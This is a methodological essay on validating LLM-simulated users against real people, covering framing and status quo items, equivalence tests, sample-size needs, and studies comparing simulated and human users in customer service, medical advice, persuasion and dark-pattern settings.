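Rewording a famous problem is not enough to make it new to a model. Experiments on *soft contamination*, training text that repeats a test question in different words, found such duplicates for 76% of one set of programming problems and 100% of another. Filters that look for matching strings of words miss these duplicates, and training on them raised test scores by up to 22 percentage points. A version of the disease problem that only changes the disease is probably just as familiar to a model as the original.

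A fresh framing item should therefore keep the logic of the original and change everything else, including the numbers. For example, a simulated user who runs a food bank asks an assistant for help with a volunteer schedule. A few messages in, the user mentions that the freezer has failed with 480 meals inside. The assistant sets out two options and asks which one to put in the plan.

| | Move what fits into a neighbor's freezer | Wait for the repair technician |
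|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 120 meals are kept | One-in-four chance that all 480 are kept, three-in-four chance that none are |
| Loss wording | 360 meals are thrown out | One-in-four chance that none are thrown out, three-in-four chance that all 480 are |

Both options keep 120 meals on average. One version mentions only meals kept and the other only meals thrown out, because stating both can remove the framing effect in people. The evaluator scripts the assistant's message so that only this wording differs between versions, and randomizes the order of the options. The user then chooses in its reply, in the middle of an ordinary task.

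A status quo item can follow the same plan. The user might run a café and compare two bread suppliers, one cheaper and the other more punctual. In one version the café already buys from the cheaper supplier, in another it buys from the punctual one, and in a third it has not opened yet.

There is a serious argument against hiding the experiment's purpose from the model. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and that its guesses can change with the treatment. When they raised the price of a grocery product, GPT-4o mini also assumed that the customer had paid more for it last time. The simulated customers' purchases rose and then fell as the price increased, while real customers bought less. Telling the models that the price was random reduced errors for every model tested, by 1% to over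 60%.

That remedy does not suit simulated users, however, because the prompt that revealed the design also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers, and a simulated user has to remain the customer. The new role may also account for some of the improvement. It is better to state any fact that the wording might lead the model to guess, such as whether the neighbor's freezer is reliable, and to keep it the same in both versions. A few such facts are enough, since an added fact can outweigh everything else in the prompt. When Gui and Toubia added a competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor.

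Afterward, the evaluator can show the conversation to a fresh copy of the model and ask what it might be testing, as Barrie and Törnberg did. Because asking this suggests that there is an experiment to find, the evaluator should also show the model similar conversations that contain none. A stronger check is to run the items again and name the experiment. If the bias hardly changes, recognition probably matters little. If it changes a lot, for example from 2 points to 62, the evaluator should use the result from the run that didn't name the experiment.

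### The cost in new human data

A newly written item has no published human result, and the results for the original item may not apply to it. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, people's ratings of the original and altered items correlated at only 0.54, so scoring the models against the old ratings would have rewarded them for ignoring the changes. Human results are more likely to carry over to new framing items than to new status quo items, though the size of the human framing effect still varies.

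The evaluator therefore has to recruit people for each new item and give them the same conversation, including the assistant's scripted message. Measuring a human effect to within 0.2 in Cohen's h takes about 190 people per wording, or 380 for a framing item with two wordings. If each person saw only one item, ten items would need about 3,800 people, more than twice the final sample in Pilli and Nallur's chatbot experiments.

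The items also lose value once they are public, because later models may train on them. Keeping them private keeps them useful for longer but prevents other researchers from checking them. An evaluator could publish each set after retiring it, but would then have to pay for new human data for each replacement set.

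## How to score the comparison between simulated and real people

The evaluator compares the choices that people and simulated participants make on the same fresh items. A simulator (a model with its persona, instructions and sampling settings) can match people closely in one respect and be badly wrong in another, so the evaluator has to decide what should match, and how closely, before looking at the results.

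### Six levels of agreement

The table lists six things to compare, roughly from easiest to hardest. The examples use human data from the pooled disease-type studies. In those studies, 63% of people chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% chose it under loss wording, which gives an h of 0.44.

| What has to match | Statistic | A simulator that matches here but fails in the next row |
|---|---|---|
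| Direction of the effect | Sign of h | Shares of 84% and 5%, which differ in the right direction but give an h of 1.87 |
| Size of the effect | Simulated h minus human h | Shares of 97% and 85%, which give an h of 0.45 but with far too many sure choices |
| Base rate of each choice | Simulated share minus human share, under each wording | Shares of 63% and 41% with and without mental load, when load changes people's choices |
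| Change under load | Simulated change in h minus human change in h | 1,000 copies of one persona that responds to wording and load like the average person |
| Spread across people | Variance of each person's total over several items | The right mix of people, with their answers assigned to the wrong individuals |
| Individual choices | Correlation between real and simulated answers among people who saw the same wording | (last level) |

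The shares of 84% and 5% are the ones Chandramouli and Gernand found for Llama 4 Maverick. The other examples are hypothetical.

Effect size and base rates need separate checks because h counts the same percentage-point difference as larger near 0% or 100%. If 97% of simulated users choose an option under one wording and 85% under another, rewording changes the choices of 120 in every 1,000, while it would change those of 220 in every 1,000 real users. An evaluator who checked only h would approve this simulator and underestimate the harm by almost half.

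Measuring how much people differ from one another requires asking each person more than one question. Suppose each person answers ten items under gain wording. If everybody has a 63% chance of taking the sure option each time, the number of sure options chosen per person has a standard deviation of about 1.5. If half the people have a 90% chance and the other half 36%, the group average is still 63%, but the standard deviation is 3.0.

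The idea of comparing individual answers, as well as their spread, comes from Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They studied digital twins, which are models that predict a real person's later answers from their past ones. Shuffling the twins' answers among people who saw the same wording would leave every group figure unchanged but destroy all information about individuals. Unshuffled answers can come close to this. On a framing task, the standardized effect (Cohen's d) was 0.76 in people and 0.94 in their twins, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003.

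A simulation can do relatively well at a higher level and still fail a lower one. In the same study, the task with the highest individual correlation, 0.26, had an effect in the wrong direction. A safety evaluation that estimates how many users an assistant sways depends mainly on getting the effect size and the base rates right. Individual accuracy matters only if each simulated user stands for a particular person.

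### Why two significant results are not agreement

Many studies count an effect as replicated when it is statistically significant and in the same direction in both people and simulated participants. But significance depends on sample size as well as effect size. With 10,000 simulated answers per wording, an h of 0.05 and an h of 1.87 are both significant, so both would count as matching the human h of 0.44. With only 20 people per wording, a human effect of 0.44 would not be significant (z = 1.4), so a perfectly accurate simulator would seem to show an effect that people lack.

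*This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in simulation, depending on the model.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments. Most of the human results were not significant, so a rule that always predicts no effect matched them on significance in 93 of 156 comparisons. GPT-4 matched them in 91 or 110, depending on how its standard errors are calculated.

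Testing whether the simulated and human effects differ significantly is no better, because the test is easier to pass when the study is small. With 20 people per wording and a human h of 0.44, any simulated h from about −0.18 to 1.06 passes, including zero.

### An equivalence test, worked through

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin, δ, which is the largest error that would be tolerable, and the simulator passes only if the data rule out a larger one. With n people and m simulated answers per wording,

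D = simulated h − human h

SE = √(2/n + 2/m)

and the simulator passes if |D| + 1.645·SE is less than δ. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for D to lie between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range.

Suppose 500 people and 10,000 simulated participants answer under each wording. The margin is 0.2, which is about 10 percentage points when choices are split nearly evenly. The standard error is √(2/500 + 2/10,000) = 0.065, so the interval extends 0.107 on either side of D.

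| Simulator | Sure option, gain and loss wording | h | D | 90% interval for D | Verdict on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to people | 66% and 41% | 0.51 | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.17 | Pass |
| Somewhat too biased | 70% and 40% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.28 | Unresolved |
| Far too biased | 84% and 5% | 1.87 | 1.42 | 1.32 to 1.53 | Fail |
| Too cautious under both wordings | 97% and 85% | 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.11 | Pass |
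| Rule that predicts no effect | equal | 0 | −0.44 | −0.55 to −0.34 | Fail |

The overcautious simulator passes the test on the size of the effect, so the evaluator also needs to test the share for each wording. The simulator fails that test because its 97% is 34 points above the human figure.

The "unresolved" verdict applies when an interval crosses the margin. It follows *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), which compared simulated and real survey answers using a margin of 10 percentage points. Nearly half of the 14,388 differences between countries in that study were unresolved, because the samples could not support scoring them as passes or failures.

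The margin should depend on how the evaluator will use the simulator. Someone who needs to distinguish a slant that moves 20% of users from one that moves 10% cannot accept errors much above 10 points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead sets its margin as a fraction of the differences among human annotators, which is reasonable if those differences are already acceptable in practice. The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterward can be fitted to the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each result would satisfy. It correctly describes these figures as errors that the data rule out, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

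The margin also has to be well below the human effect. Shao and colleagues point out that a rule predicting no effect passes whenever the human h plus 1.645 times its standard error is below the margin. In the worked example that sum is 0.55, so a simulator that ignores wording altogether would pass with a margin of 0.6. The evaluator can calculate this sum before running any simulation.

In the 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions passed 58 of the 156 comparisons at a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. The no-effect rule also passed 42 of those 58. Simulated participants who were unaffected by the experimental treatments, but whose answers were as noisy as GPT-4's, would have passed about 61. GPT-4 did have some predictive ability. It passed 16 of the 84 comparisons that the no-effect rule failed, when about 1.6 would be expected by chance.

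Shao and colleagues then had the same problem in their own experiment. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate people who learn how many of their fellow citizens support action on climate change. The simulated effects on willingness to speak up about the climate differed from the human effects by less than the margin of 0.1 standard deviations. But the human effects were only 0.007 and 0.031, so a prediction of no effect would also have passed, and two other models passed the first comparison with small effects in the wrong direction. In the experiment behind that comparison, real people changed their beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's simulated people changed theirs by 0.065.

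A test of status quo bias under cognitive load has the same problem. In Pilli and Nallur's data, load barely changed people's bias, so a simulator that doesn't respond to load at all would pass.

### How many people the test needs

Showing that a simulator matches people takes far more participants than showing that people have a bias. The figures below are for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of reaching the conclusion if it is true. The figures for matching also assume unlimited simulated answers and a simulator that matches people exactly.

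| Conclusion | People per arm | Arms | People in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| People show a framing effect of 0.44 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| The simulator's framing effect is within 0.2 of people's | 430 | 2 | 860 |
| Load changes people's framing effect by 0.525 | 114 | 4 | 455 |
| Load changes people's framing effect by 0.3 | 350 | 4 | 1,400 |
| The simulator's change under load is within 0.2 of people's | 860 | 4 | 3,400 |

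The rows on people's change under load come from n = 4·(2.8/change)². The 4 comes from the four groups being compared, and the 2.8 is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 for 80% power. Pilli and Nallur's risky-choice problem, where h rose by 0.525, had only about 44 people per arm.

An evaluator needs more people if the simulator is slightly inaccurate. If its true error is 0.1, the evaluator would need about 1,240 people per wording for the simulator to have an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.2.

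Extra simulated answers cannot make up for too few people, because they shrink 2/m toward zero but leave 2/n unchanged. With 44 people per wording, 1.645·√(2/44) is 0.35, so no simulator can pass at a smaller margin, even with a million answers. Shao and colleagues ran into this limit in a simulation of group discussions. In the human experiment, which had 70 groups per arm, an AI facilitator brought out 2.9 more facts, but the standard error was large enough that no simulation could pass with a margin below 1.33 facts, almost half the effect.

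Extra answers to one scenario also provide no information about other scenarios. Adding models has limits too, because models make some of the same mistakes. Zerhoudi found that six simulators from four model families shared 58% of their error variance, so they could agree closely and still be wrong.

An evaluator can learn more from the same number of human participants by dividing them among several items. Dividing a thousand people among ten framing items, with 50 per wording, measures the average effect across those items as precisely as using all thousand on one item would measure that item's effect. The effect on each item is then uncertain by about 0.4 either way, but the result no longer depends on the freezer story alone.

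### Three rules to compare against

A simulator's error means little until the evaluator knows how well much cheaper methods would do.

A simulator should at least do better than the no-effect rule, but one that exaggerates effects may not. Suppose people's h on five framing items is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and a simulator doubles every effect. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the human effects, but their average absolute error is 0.44, the same as for predicting zero each time. GPT-4's predictions for the 70 experiments correlated with the human effects at 0.81 but reduced the squared error by only 10% compared with predicting no effect. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions using the other experiments in the set, the reduction rose to 66%.

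A rule that always predicts the average human effect is harder to beat. On the five items it would predict 0.44 every time, with an average error of 0.17. A meta-analysis already provides the average, so a simulator is useful only if it shows which items have larger or smaller effects than usual. To keep the comparison fair, the average should come from earlier studies or from the items that the evaluator is not scoring.

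The third comparison is a second human sample of the same size. Two samples of 500 people per wording would differ in h by about 0.07 on average through chance alone, and two samples of 45 by about 0.24. A simulator whose error is smaller than this chance difference predicts the human result better than repeating the study would. This is possible because a large simulation has almost no sampling noise. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared simulated users with a no-effect prediction and a second human sample on people's reliance on AI answers, and the best simulated users did worse than both.

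### Why individual answers are a poor target

People do not always give the same answer twice, so no simulator can predict every individual choice. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured this inconsistency in 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions. About two weeks after the third of four survey rounds, participants repeated 17 tasks, most of them classic tests of bias, in the same version they had seen before. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For a scale, it is one minus the distance between the two answers divided by the scale's range.

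People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Digital twins running on GPT-4.1-mini reached 71.7%, which Toubia and colleagues express as 88% of the human figure. But random guessing scored 59.2%, which is already 72% of the human figure. The twins therefore closed about 56% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

A simulator can score higher than a person's own retest consistency just by predicting the more common answer, so that consistency is not a strict ceiling either. Someone who chooses at random, with a 70% chance of taking the sure option each time, gives the same answer twice in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). A simulator that always predicts "sure" would be right in 70% of cases.

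These accuracy figures also provide very little information about framing. Each person in Twin-2K-500 saw only one wording of the framing problem, and the same one again at the retest, so nobody can calculate an individual's framing effect. *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale* makes this point about framing tasks in general, which psychologists designed to compare groups.

Even when researchers can measure an effect in each person, a strong effect in the group may rank individuals poorly. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, had students complete seven well-established attention and reaction-time tasks twice, three weeks apart. They measured reliability as

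variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

An experiment gives its clearest result when everybody shows about the same effect, but the small variance between people lowers reliability. One task measured how much arrows pointing the opposite way slow a person's response to a central arrow. The measurement error was 15 milliseconds in two separate groups of students, yet reliability was 0.40 in one and 0.57 in the other, presumably because the second group varied more. Another task measured how much faster people recognize a large letter than the small letters that form it. This effect was highly robust but had a reliability of zero.

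Low reliability also limits how well any simulator can do. If a measure's reliability is 0.40, even perfect predictions of each person's true tendency would correlate with the observed scores at only √0.40, or about 0.63. The same reasoning applies to framing, but these values do not, because none of the seven tasks involved it.

Longer tests can help measure individual differences. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a framing measure built from gain and loss versions of several problems. It had a large average effect (d = 1.05) and an internal consistency of 0.74, so people who were swayed on some problems tended to be swayed on others. However, simulated participants who see both wordings can guess the purpose of the test much more easily. Most evaluators should leave individual prediction out of the pass criteria.

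### Combining a small human sample with simulated answers

Instead of asking whether simulated answers can replace human ones, an evaluator can use both. Prediction-powered inference is a method that corrects a large set of simulated answers with a small set of real ones. The evaluator has n people with both a real and a simulated answer, and N further profiles with simulated answers only. The estimate is

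λ·(average simulated answer for the N profiles) + average over the n people of (real answer − λ·simulated answer)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the simulation gets. Suppose 60% of 200 people take the sure option, the simulator predicts 90% for those same people, and it predicts 92% for 10,000 others. With λ at 1, the estimate is 0.92 + (0.60 − 0.90), or 62%. The simulator's 30-point error has dropped out. With λ at 0, the estimate is the human 60%, and the simulation plays no part.

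Simulated answers make the estimate more precise only if the simulator predicts which people differ from the average. They reduce the variance by at most a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. For a framing effect, ρ is measured among people who saw the same wording. Replacing a tenth of the human sample requires ρ above 0.316, and replacing half requires ρ above 0.71.

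Current simulators are far from that. The highest correlation that Wang and colleagues found across 12 tasks from Twin-2K-500 was 0.26, which adds about as much information as recruiting 7% more people. The framing task's correlation of 0.003 adds practically nothing. When they removed 10% of the human answers and tried to replace the lost information with digital twins, they failed in all 500 attempts on every task. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a slightly better result from Broska and colleagues, who added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions.

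The method's main advantage is that it stays valid when the simulator is poor, as long as the people and the profiles come from the same population. *This human study did not involve human subjects* contrasts this with the usual practice of checking a simulator on some tasks and then trusting it on others, which has no such guarantee. High accuracy does not guarantee valid results. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, model-generated labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model's errors are related to the variable under study, such as the wording.

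For a safety evaluation, the correction requires some real people to talk to the assistant under test. That is worth paying for when a decision depends on the number of users harmed. A bias battery is still needed for the many evaluations that have no human data.

A battery can still support a limited statistical claim. If the evaluator lists every scenario of interest, picks some at random and collects human answers only for those, the simulator's error on the sample is a fair estimate of its error on the whole list. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, this holds even if the model has memorized some of the scenarios. The estimate does not apply to scenarios outside the list.

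### A defensible test

A test of framing that meets these requirements could run as follows:

1. Before collecting any data, write down the simulator's exact set-up, which should match the safety evaluation, along with the margins and the analysis.
2. Build a long list of fresh framing items by combining topics, stakes and odds, and draw ten at random.
3. Recruit 1,000 people, 50 for each wording of each item. Each person answers one version of one item, within the same scripted conversation that the simulated participants see.
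4. Collect at least 1,000 simulated answers for each version, so that nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.
5. Pass the simulator only if the 90% interval for its error in average h lies within 0.2, and the intervals for its error in the average share under each wording lie within 10 percentage points. If the claim covers the whole list of items, widen the intervals to allow for differences between items.
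6. Publish the largest margin at which a no-effect rule would still fail, and the simulator's average error per item next to the errors of the three comparison rules. With ten items, only a large advantage over the average human effect will be clear.
7. Report the change under load with its interval, and make it a condition for passing only with about 3,400 people and a human change well above the margin.
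8. Report unresolved results as unresolved, and recruit more people if the decision depends on them.

A status quo test can follow the same plan, with the two status quo arms in place of the two wordings.

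## Whether passing the test predicts how a simulated user behaves in an evaluation

A simulator that passes a framing and status quo test may still respond to an assistant quite differently from real people. How likely this is depends on the test's criterion validity, meaning how well its scores predict the outcome of interest. In a safety evaluation, that outcome might be the share of users who follow an assistant's bad advice or change their minds when it pressures them.

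No published study seems to have measured criterion validity, which here means whether simulators that score better on a bias battery also come closer to real users' results in an evaluation. To measure it, researchers would give the battery to many simulators and run the same simulators through an evaluation that real users had also completed. Several studies compare simulated and real users on the same interactive task, but they do not also give the simulators a bias battery.

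Research on personality questionnaires is the nearest substitute for direct evidence, and it is not encouraging. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes work by Han and colleagues in which models' answers formed coherent personality profiles but failed to predict their choices in behavioral tasks. It also points out that this was a hard test, because the models answered the questionnaire and did the tasks in separate sessions and so could not see their questionnaire answers when they made their choices. A bias battery faces the same difficulty if the evaluator runs it separately from the safety conversations. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) identifies another weakness in questionnaires, that their items can make it obvious what they measure.

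A battery records choices instead of self-descriptions, so it may predict behavior better than a questionnaire. But models simulate behavior less accurately than opinions. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they reproduced published findings about real users. The simulated users averaged 65.9 on attitudes and 56.1 on behavior, where they had to respond to cues in a particular situation.

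### Customers who make the assistant's job easy

In the largest comparison of simulators, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight. They then had 31 simulators play the same customers with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and as many as 77.8% with simulated customers.

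Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and quietly try something else when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's messages. Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's. An agent that depends on clear instructions will look better with these customers than with a person who forgets the order number and gets annoyed.

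The published scores also allow a rough check on whether general realism predicts outcomes. For 16 of the simulators, the main results give four scores for human-like behavior and one for the error in the agent's success rate across easy and hard tasks. The average of the four behavior scores has a correlation of about −0.65 with that error, so the more human-like simulators tended to give more accurate results. But much of this correlation comes from models specialized in simulating people, two of which had the largest errors. Among the 12 general-purpose models, the correlation is only about −0.17. GPT-4o had the smallest error of all, although its style was among the least human-like.

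A bias battery might likewise screen out very poor simulators without helping an evaluator choose among the rest. A study of about 29 simulators could test this, with an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between battery scores and outcome errors, provided the simulators were not all variants of a few models. Zhou and colleagues had 31, and giving those simulators a battery would be cheap compared with recruiting 451 people. The result would be better evidence than there is now, although success in customer service does not measure harm.

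*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the error depends on who the real users are. The researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. For Americans, the agent's success rate differed from its success rate with simulated users by an average of 15.1 percentage points across six levels of task difficulty.

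The errors went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five (60%), it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of the first gap is probably an artifact, because the researchers picked those tasks for their five failures, which can be bad luck. Luck is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

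Simulated customers matched some groups less closely than others. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in 100,000 paired dialogues, where models were better at simulating people who already wrote like the model. An evaluator who tests a simulator against one pool of people therefore learns little about how well it represents another.

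### Patients who get better advice than people do

The clearest case of a simulation producing a wrong result about safety comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what kind of care they needed. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

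On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted them named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person left important information out of their first message. Even when a model suggested the right condition, people often left it out of their answer.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 300 simulated patients. These patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, while real users of the models chose the right level less than 44.2% of the time. The reported odds imply that the control group named a relevant condition in at most about 48% of cases. Comparing the simulated patients with that group would therefore suggest that the models help people recognize an illness, but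 real users of the models did worse at this than the control group.

The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing care in one scenario than in another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the model, and these estimates were uncertain. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. Simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

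These models date from 2024, and better ones might give clearer advice. But the simulation might not become more accurate, because a newer model playing the patient may also describe symptoms better.

### Trusting an answer because of how it sounds

Wang and Hu tested something closer to framing by giving open models the printed questions from an earlier study called Rel-A.I. In that study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Averaged over five subject areas, they relied on it 87% of the time when it sounded certain and 9% when it sounded unsure.

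Some of the models hardly resembled people. Phi 3.5, a small model from Microsoft, relied on confident answers 93% of the time and on unsure ones 77% of the time. The smallest Qwen model never relied on an answer at all. Wang and Hu also tested larger models with a more careful method, recording the probability of each of two options and averaging over both orders of the options. The best model, Mistral Small, still differed from people by an average of 22.5 percentage points in how often it relied on an answer.

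It did no better on differences between subjects, such as whether people trust an AI system more on mathematics than on law. Its average error there was 8.3 points. Predicting no difference gave an error of 4.6 points, and a second sample of people would have given about 3.5.

One of the larger Qwen models ranked the 15 combinations of subject and confidence in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its rates were off by 30.9 points on average. The order mostly reflects people's greater trust in confident answers, which is easy to predict without a simulator. All these models are at least two years old, so newer models may make smaller errors.

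### Customers who keep listening to the sales pitch

People in laboratory studies usually play a role with a goal that the researchers chose, so they have no real reason to walk away. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this problem by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut off a sample of these conversations at several points and asked a model to write the customer's next message. Chen then used another prompt to classify the real and simulated messages by how interested the customer seemed.

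After a sales pitch, 45% of the real messages showed a customer considering the purchase, compared with 75% of the simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The simulation was therefore least accurate when the agent applied pressure, which is when accuracy matters most in a test of manipulation.

Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This removed nearly all of the average error, but the simulator still seemed slightly too interested for customers who never paid, and now seemed not interested enough for those who did. Chen concludes that prompting only moves the error from one group to the other.

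I don't think that follows, because the simulator has no information about who will eventually pay, whereas a real customer's next message already contains a hint. Even if a simulator produced the right mix of replies overall, its replies would seem too keen for customers who later left and too reluctant for those who later paid. The instruction may have worked better than Chen believes, although the comparison of replies to sales pitches used only the simulator without that instruction.

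Other attempts to make simulated users less patient have had mixed results. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one. A simulator given only instructions stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. Two others were given real conversations with the helpful assistant, one as training data and one as examples in its prompt. Both became more frustrated with the bad assistant, although they had never seen anyone talk to it. But a program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones identified nearly all of the simulated ones.

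*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a model's internal signals to make it act more like a user and less like an assistant. The share of conversations in which the model would have given up rose from 48% to 67%, but the point at which it gave up matched the point at which the real person left at most 5.9% of the time. Matching how often people leave is easier than predicting who will leave and when. In simulated math tutoring, the adjustment also exaggerated the behaviors described in the simulated user's instructions, by 17.9 points compared with real students.

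### Persuasion with real and simulated targets

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of manipulation. GPT-5 tried to change people's minds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid," and participants rated their agreement after each message. About half of the people analyzed barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partway back.

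Moore and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated target. One was an ordinary language model. The other stored several related beliefs as numbers, updated them after each message, and used a language model only to interpret messages and write replies.

On one claim, the simulators predicted particular people's final beliefs with average errors of 14.5 points out of 100 for the ordinary model and 14.3 for the one with explicit beliefs. Predicting from other people with similar starting beliefs gave an average error of 15.1. By this measure, the three methods were almost equally accurate.

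A second test clearly distinguished the two simulated targets. Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a program that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The ordinary target moved 7.6 points more in response to this program than to GPT-5, while the target with explicit beliefs moved 6.9 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the ordinary target's agreement at about 3%, but the program raised it to 92%.

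The repetition test had no human group, and repetition may sway people a little too, but it is hard to believe that it persuades them better than GPT-5 does. The choice of simulator also changed which persuaders looked most dangerous. The repeating program ranked second out of six against the ordinary target, ahead of most of the leading models, but last against the target with explicit beliefs.

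A validation study could use existing human results for this kind of outcome. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, covers nine studies with 10,101 people. It compares changes in beliefs and behavior between people who talked to a model and people who only read information cards. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses an existing collection of online arguments in which people confirmed which arguments had changed their minds. Researchers could give simulators a bias battery and then measure how well each one reproduces either set of results.

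### Preselected options and misleading wording

Most of these failures have little to do with framing or status quo bias. Online shopping is a closer comparison because many websites use dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they did not intend. For example, a preselected protection plan works like a status quo option because the customer gets it by doing nothing.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added dark patterns to real shopping websites and tested 29 people and five AI agents that can operate a browser. Overall, people avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time and the agents 62% to 68%. People avoided preselected options 44% of the time and the agents 13% to 37%. For confusing wording, such as double negatives, the rates were 47% for people and 34% to 52% for the agents.

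Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and any agent on any single type of dark pattern but, as with the bias tasks, this does not establish that they match. The agent that did worst with preselected options avoided them 31 percentage points less often than people did. With only about 30 attempts on each side, a rough 95% interval for that gap is 10 to 51 points. The difference stops being significant only after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

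*DECEPTICON* (2025) reports a very different result for agents than SusBench does. Dark patterns worked on agents more than 70% of the time, but on people only 31% to 33% of the time, which is about the same as in SusBench. They also worked better on larger models and on those that reasoned more. The disagreement is hard to explain because the two benchmarks used different websites, tasks and agents. But it suggests that a simulator that matches people on preselected options in one setting may not match them in another.

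People and LLM agents can give in to dark patterns at the same rate for different reasons. Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that people gave in through habit and mental shortcuts, while agents often put finishing the task first even when they had noticed the dark pattern. A warning on the page might therefore help people who had overlooked the dark pattern but not an agent that had noticed it and carried on.

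None of these agents was instructed to imitate a person, so the studies are only indirect evidence about simulated users. They do show that a useful validation study could measure responses to preselected options, which are similar to the battery's tasks and can leave users worse off.

### What a bias battery could have caught

| How simulated users or agents differed from people | Setting | Would a framing or status quo task reveal it? |
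|---|---|---|
| Gave full details at once and stayed polite | Customer service | No |
| Stayed patient with an unhelpful assistant | Clothes shopping | No |
| Kept considering a purchase after a pitch | Matchmaking service | Probably not |
| Matched some groups of speakers worse than others | Customer service | Only with separate human results for each group |
| Nearly all made the same choice | Medical advice | Yes, if the test checks the share choosing each option |
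| Relied on AI answers far too often or too rarely | Questions in five subjects | Perhaps, through the same check |
| Gave in to simple repetition | Persuasion | No, this needs its own task |
| Kept preselected options more often | Online shopping | Yes |

In the sales result, real and simulated messages from customers who never paid showed a decision to buy equally often, in 4.3% of cases. So these simulated customers did not seem too ready to buy, as they might have been with too little status quo bias, since not buying is a kind of status quo. But they asked about prices when real customers would have said they were busy. A status quo task would miss this difference because it records only the final choice.

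The battery would also miss unusual knowledge. Meshi and Goldman note that simulated shoppers can have an almost encyclopedic grasp of a subject. This would help them resist a false claim without changing how they choose between two equivalent gambles.

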